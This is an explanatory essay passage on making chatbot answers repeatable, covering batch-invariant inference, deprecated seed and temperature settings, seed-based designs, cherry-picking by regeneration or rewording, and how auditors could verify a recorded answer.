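Always adding numbers in the same order rules out some shortcuts, so the server runs more slowly. In Thinking Machines' speed test, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the ordinary code. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the ordinary code.

Other developers soon adopted the idea. SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, added it and cut the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). A rival program, vLLM, also has a batch-invariant mode. The slowdown varies widely with the model and hardware. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the existing deterministic modes of the two programs took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The method it introduces took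 only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, because it keeps most of the software's fast routines and fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch. These are the inventors' own measurements, on two open-weight models, with the method tuned for each level of traffic. If they hold up elsewhere, speed will no longer be a strong argument against repeatable answers.

A company could also make only some answers repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text in the usual fast way, checks it against a repeatable calculation and rewrites it where the two differ. The extra computation is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable answers. *BlockLock* also protects only selected requests. But nobody knows in advance which answer will be used in a political argument, so the company would need to let users turn repeatability on before asking. It would then be fair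 to ask a critic who had left it off to try again with it on.

### What outsiders can control now

Outsiders have less control over sampling than they had three years ago. In November 2023 OpenAI let developers set a seed, and promised "(mostly) consistent outputs". It also returned a fingerprint, a code that changed when OpenAI altered its servers' configuration, so developers could tell whether such a change might explain a different answer.

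OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) shows that a fixed seed does not guarantee identical answers. A model wrote a short news item about a journey to Mars five times, with the same seed, a temperature of zero and the same fingerprint. Only two of the five texts were identical. The others differed mainly in length and ending, and all five reported the successful landing of the Perseverance rover. The five items written without a seed varied far more, and one reported that SpaceX had launched the first crewed mission to Mars.

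Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, had a similar result. Its *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* shows the openings of three stories about the universe that GPT-4o generated with seed 42. Two were identical, and the third diverged in the third sentence. The company warned that some variation was "not uncommon" even with the same seed and fingerprint, especially in longer answers.

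*Create chat completion*, OpenAI's current reference for one of its programming interfaces, marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on them. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer said that the newer interface OpenAI recommends has no seed setting. Another developer replied that the feature had been a "false promise" from the start.

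Testers have also lost the temperature setting on the leading models:

- OpenAI's GPT-6 models accept a temperature only when their reasoning is switched off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Testers can switch it off on GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.
- Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an error if a developer asks for anything but the default temperature. Anthropic adds that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models either.
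- Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can also reject the setting. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts it, as a note on watermarking in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) shows.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores a temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 without reporting an error. An auditor using it could set the temperature to zero, see no warning, and publish the results as deterministic even though Claude had been sampling as usual.

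OpenAI's restrictions also affect log probabilities, which a tester can convert into the probability the model assigned to each token. For a chatbot that answers a question "Yes" 51% of the time and "No" 49%, they could reveal the near-tie in a single run. Without them, a tester needs about 10,000 runs to find out whether "Yes" is really ahead. Newer OpenAI models also reject the setting that used to return several answers to one request, so each run needs a separate request. Losing log probabilities matters less with a reasoning model, because it may settle on a verdict before it writes the first visible word, and that word's probability would then be little help in estimating how often the model reaches the other verdict.

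Because of this, no one outside these companies can show, by regenerating a particular published answer, that it came from a particular model. An auditor can still measure how often a model gives an answer, since that only takes repeated runs.

### Three designs and a 51% to 49% split

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot whether a governor's housing plan has worked. The model has a 51% chance of starting its answer with "Yes" and a 49% chance of starting with "No", and the rest of the answer supports that first word. Today, about 5,100 people would read that the plan had worked and 4,900 that it hadn't. A critic of the governor who kept regenerating the answer would have a 97% chance of getting a "No" within five tries.

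A company could make a chatbot's answers repeatable in three ways. All three also need batch-invariant code, or something close to it, so that rounding differences don't change the answers.

| Design | What the 10,000 people get | What regenerating does |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot always picks the likeliest token | All get "Yes" | Nothing |
| The software computes the seed from the question | All get the same answer, which has a 49% chance of being "No" | Nothing |
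| The software picks a random seed and records it | About 5,100 get "Yes" and 4,900 get "No", and each answer can be recomputed | Draws a new answer with a new seed |

Always picking the most likely token is the simplest design, and it prevents the critic from getting a "No" by regenerating. But it gives everyone a "Yes" even when "Yes" leads by only two points. If a minor update moved the split to 49% "Yes" and 51% "No", all 10,000 people would get "No" the next day. Anyone who compared screenshots from the two days would reasonably suspect that the company had changed the model's politics.

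The most likely first word can also lead to the less likely verdict. Suppose a model starts with "Yes" 40% of the time and goes on to praise the plan, and starts with "No" or "Unfortunately" 30% of the time each and goes on to criticise it. Sampled answers would be negative 60% of the time, but a chatbot that always picked the most likely token would praise the plan every time.

The software would use a fixed procedure to turn the text of the question into a number, called a seed, and use that seed to generate the random draws. In an example from the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), a model given "The weather today is cold and" always continues with "overcast" when the seed is 42 and with "grey" when it is 99. If the housing question produced a draw of 73, everyone who typed it would get "No", even though the model slightly favours "Yes".

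The seed has to depend on the question. If the company used one seed for everything and the first draw was 73, the chatbot would answer "No" to every yes-or-no question where "Yes" had a probability below 73%.

Anthropic already uses a related technique to watermark Claude's text. It says the watermark changes only the source of the randomness used to pick words. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, the company explains that a key and the few preceding words determine the next word. The watermark is meant to let someone check later whether Claude probably wrote a text, and Anthropic doesn't present it as a way to make answers repeat. But it shows that a large company can replace ordinary random numbers with computed ones in a product that people use daily.

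Recording a random seed keeps the variety of answers and makes each one checkable, but it doesn't stop cherry-picking. If users can choose the seed, the critic can try one after another until he gets a "No". If the software chooses it, he can regenerate the answer as he does now. Either way, he gets a genuine, repeatable "No" and leaves out the seeds that gave "Yes".

But a recorded seed would let an honest critic prove that he had run a question only once. He could post the question on Monday and announce that he would use Wednesday's winning lottery numbers as the seed. Anyone could then run the same question with the same numbers and check the answer. Since he couldn't know the numbers in advance, his answer would be as strong evidence as the single promised run described earlier. He could cheat only by announcing many questions and hoping that readers noticed just one.

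Recorded seeds would also improve comparisons between politicians. As calculated earlier, a chatbot that refuses 30% of joke requests about either of two politicians has a 21% chance of refusing only the request about the first, by luck. OpenAI's 2023 guide suggested using the same seed when comparing different prompts. Suppose the chatbot decides whether to refuse by drawing one random number between 0 and 100. With the same seed, an unbiased chatbot would refuse both requests if the number was below 30 and answer both otherwise. A chatbot that refused 60% of requests about one politician and 10% about the other would refuse only the request about the first with half of all seeds, and never only the request about the second. Real refusals depend on many draws, and the two texts soon diverge, so using the same seed would remove only some of the luck.

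### How an auditor could check a recorded run

To check a recorded answer, an auditor needs the model version, the seed, the settings and everything the model was given, including hidden instructions, memory and search results. She would then proceed as follows:

1. Run the recorded version of the model on the recorded input and compute the probability of each possible first token.
2. Use the seed to reproduce the random draw, and see which token it selects.
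3. Compare that token with the first token of the recorded answer.
4. Add the recorded token to the text, even if her own calculation selected another, and repeat the steps for the next one.

Step 4 keeps a rounding difference from affecting the rest of the check. If she let her own model generate its own answer, one flipped near-tie could lead to a completely different answer, and she couldn't tell whether the cause was rounding or forgery. Following the recorded text, she would find a single mismatch and could see how close the draw had been to the boundary.

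*DiFR* (2025) tests a method of this kind, which compares the tokens a company delivers with those a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same seed. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a cheaper, compressed version of itself. In a dispute over a screenshot, such a check could help reveal whether a company is showing auditors a better model than the one it serves customers.

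A forged passage would fail this check badly. Suppose someone replaced 20 tokens of a genuine answer with his own words, and each had a 30% chance of matching the token that the seed selected. All 20 would match about once in 30 billion attempts. A more skilful forger with his own copy of the model could change only the opening "Yes" to "No" and let the model write the rest with the original seed. Then only one token would be wrong, but the auditor could still catch him if, say, the draw was 20 and the boundary was 51, because rounding can't explain a gap that wide.

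Anyone can do this today with an open-weight model that they run themselves. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are secret, so an auditor would have to work inside the company or trust its calculation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a partial solution. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's. Once she has the answers, she asks the company to prove mathematically how closely they fit the model it claims to run. The method tolerates rounding differences, but its result combines many requests. It could therefore show that a company regularly swaps models, but not whether one disputed answer about a governor was genuine.

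*VeriLLM* (2025), designed for networks where strangers run models for one another on their own computers, also hides which requests are tests. The people running the models therefore can't behave better only when tested. Public audits of chatbots could hide their tests in the same way, since a company that recognises an auditor's account could prepare special answers for it.

A successful check would establish that the chatbot gave the answer under the recorded conditions. Forgery accusations would also become much easier to resolve. Even 20 failed reruns can be weak evidence of forgery now, but one clear failure to reproduce the answer with the recorded seed and the same version would be nearly conclusive.

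### Trying different wordings instead

A critic who can't get a new answer by regenerating can reword the question instead, asking "Has the housing plan worked?", then "Did the housing plan work?", then "Is the housing plan working?" How much this helps him depends on how the answers are made repeatable.

If the software computes the seed from the question, rewording the question has the same effect as clicking the regenerate button. Even an extra comma gives a new seed and an unrelated set of draws. Five wordings would give him the same 97% chance of a "No" on the housing plan as five runs do today. If the model's split were 80% "Yes" and 20% "No", he would need 14 wordings for a 95% chance, just as he would now need 14 runs. The company could ignore spaces and punctuation when it computes the seed, but it couldn't list every possible paraphrase.

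If the chatbot always picks the most likely token, a new wording helps him only if it makes "No" more likely than "Yes". Suppose rewording typically moves the probability of "Yes" by about five points in either direction. On the 51% to 49% question, each new wording has about a 42% chance of producing "No", and trying five gives him a 93% chance of getting at least one. On the 80% to 20% question, harmless rewording would almost never change the answer. Unlike a computed seed, always picking the most likely token therefore protects against cherry-picking when one answer is clearly more likely.

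Loaded wording, such as the contested terms that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested, can shift the probabilities much further. As the September 2026 paper on political questionnaires also found, removing randomness mostly replaces instability between runs with instability between different wordings of a question.

Still, choosing among wordings is a less effective trick than choosing among runs, because the screenshot shows the chosen wording and readers can see if it is slanted. A checker can enter the same question, confirm that it gives the published answer, and then try ten neutral versions. If nine of them give the opposite answer, the checker can publish all ten, and anyone can confirm the results in a few minutes.

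The checking procedure would have to change, though, because 20 reruns of one wording would give 20 identical answers and count as a single observation. The checker would need to vary the wording, or the seed if the company allows it.

### When the same question is not the same input

A seed fixes the random draws, but the text each draw selects also depends on the model's probabilities, which change with everything in its input. Two people can type the same question with the same seed and get different answers because one has told the chatbot that she is a landlord, or because a web search has turned up a new article. A promise that everyone gets the same answer could therefore apply only if memory and saved instructions were off, and search was either off or replaced by a saved copy of the results. Many people use chatbots with some of these features on.

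The company can also replace the model. Anthropic's release notes list five new Claude models in seven weeks, from Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Developers can sometimes keep using an exact version by giving its full name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page explains how such fixed versions keep a model's behaviour consistent, but it lists only the general name "gpt-6-astra", with no dated version. Because OpenAI is phasing out the fingerprint, outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether the system behind that name has changed.

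Fixed versions don't last either. Anthropic plans to retire the 29 September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after its date. According to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, that model will remain on Amazon's service until at least 16 April 2027, a year after its launch. A voter who saved a suspicious answer during one American midterm campaign could not count on rerunning it during the next presidential campaign. A seed would be useless by then unless the company had kept the old model, its hidden instructions and the software that ran it. The company would also have to let auditors run the model, though it could stop offering it to the public.

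### One mistake for everyone

Making a chatbot always give its most likely answer would eliminate rare mistakes but spread some common ones to everyone who asks. In the earlier example, a chatbot gave the wrong voter registration deadline 0.5% of the time and misled 5,000 of a million people. If it always gave the most likely date, it would mislead none of them. But if the wrong date had a probability of 51%, perhaps because an old deadline appears on many web pages, always giving the most likely date would mislead all million people, compared with about 510,000 if answers varied randomly.

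With a computed seed, each wording of the deadline question would have a 0.5% chance of always producing the wrong date. The average number of people misled would stay the same, but they would be concentrated among those who typed the same words. If a popular wording always produced the wrong date, hundreds of thousands of people could be misled. But an election official could find the mistake with a single query, and the company could confirm the fix with another. Today, a single query would miss an error with a 0.5% rate 199 times out of 200.

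A question about a date has a right answer to repeat, but the question of whether the governor's housing plan worked may not. Giving 10,000 people the same confident "Yes" would hide the most useful information, that the model's answers were almost evenly divided. The company could keep the answer repeatable and still show the division by running the question 100 times with different seeds and printing the result beside the answer, for example "The answer was Yes in 51 of 100 runs". Readers would then already see the other answer, so the critic would gain little by posting it.
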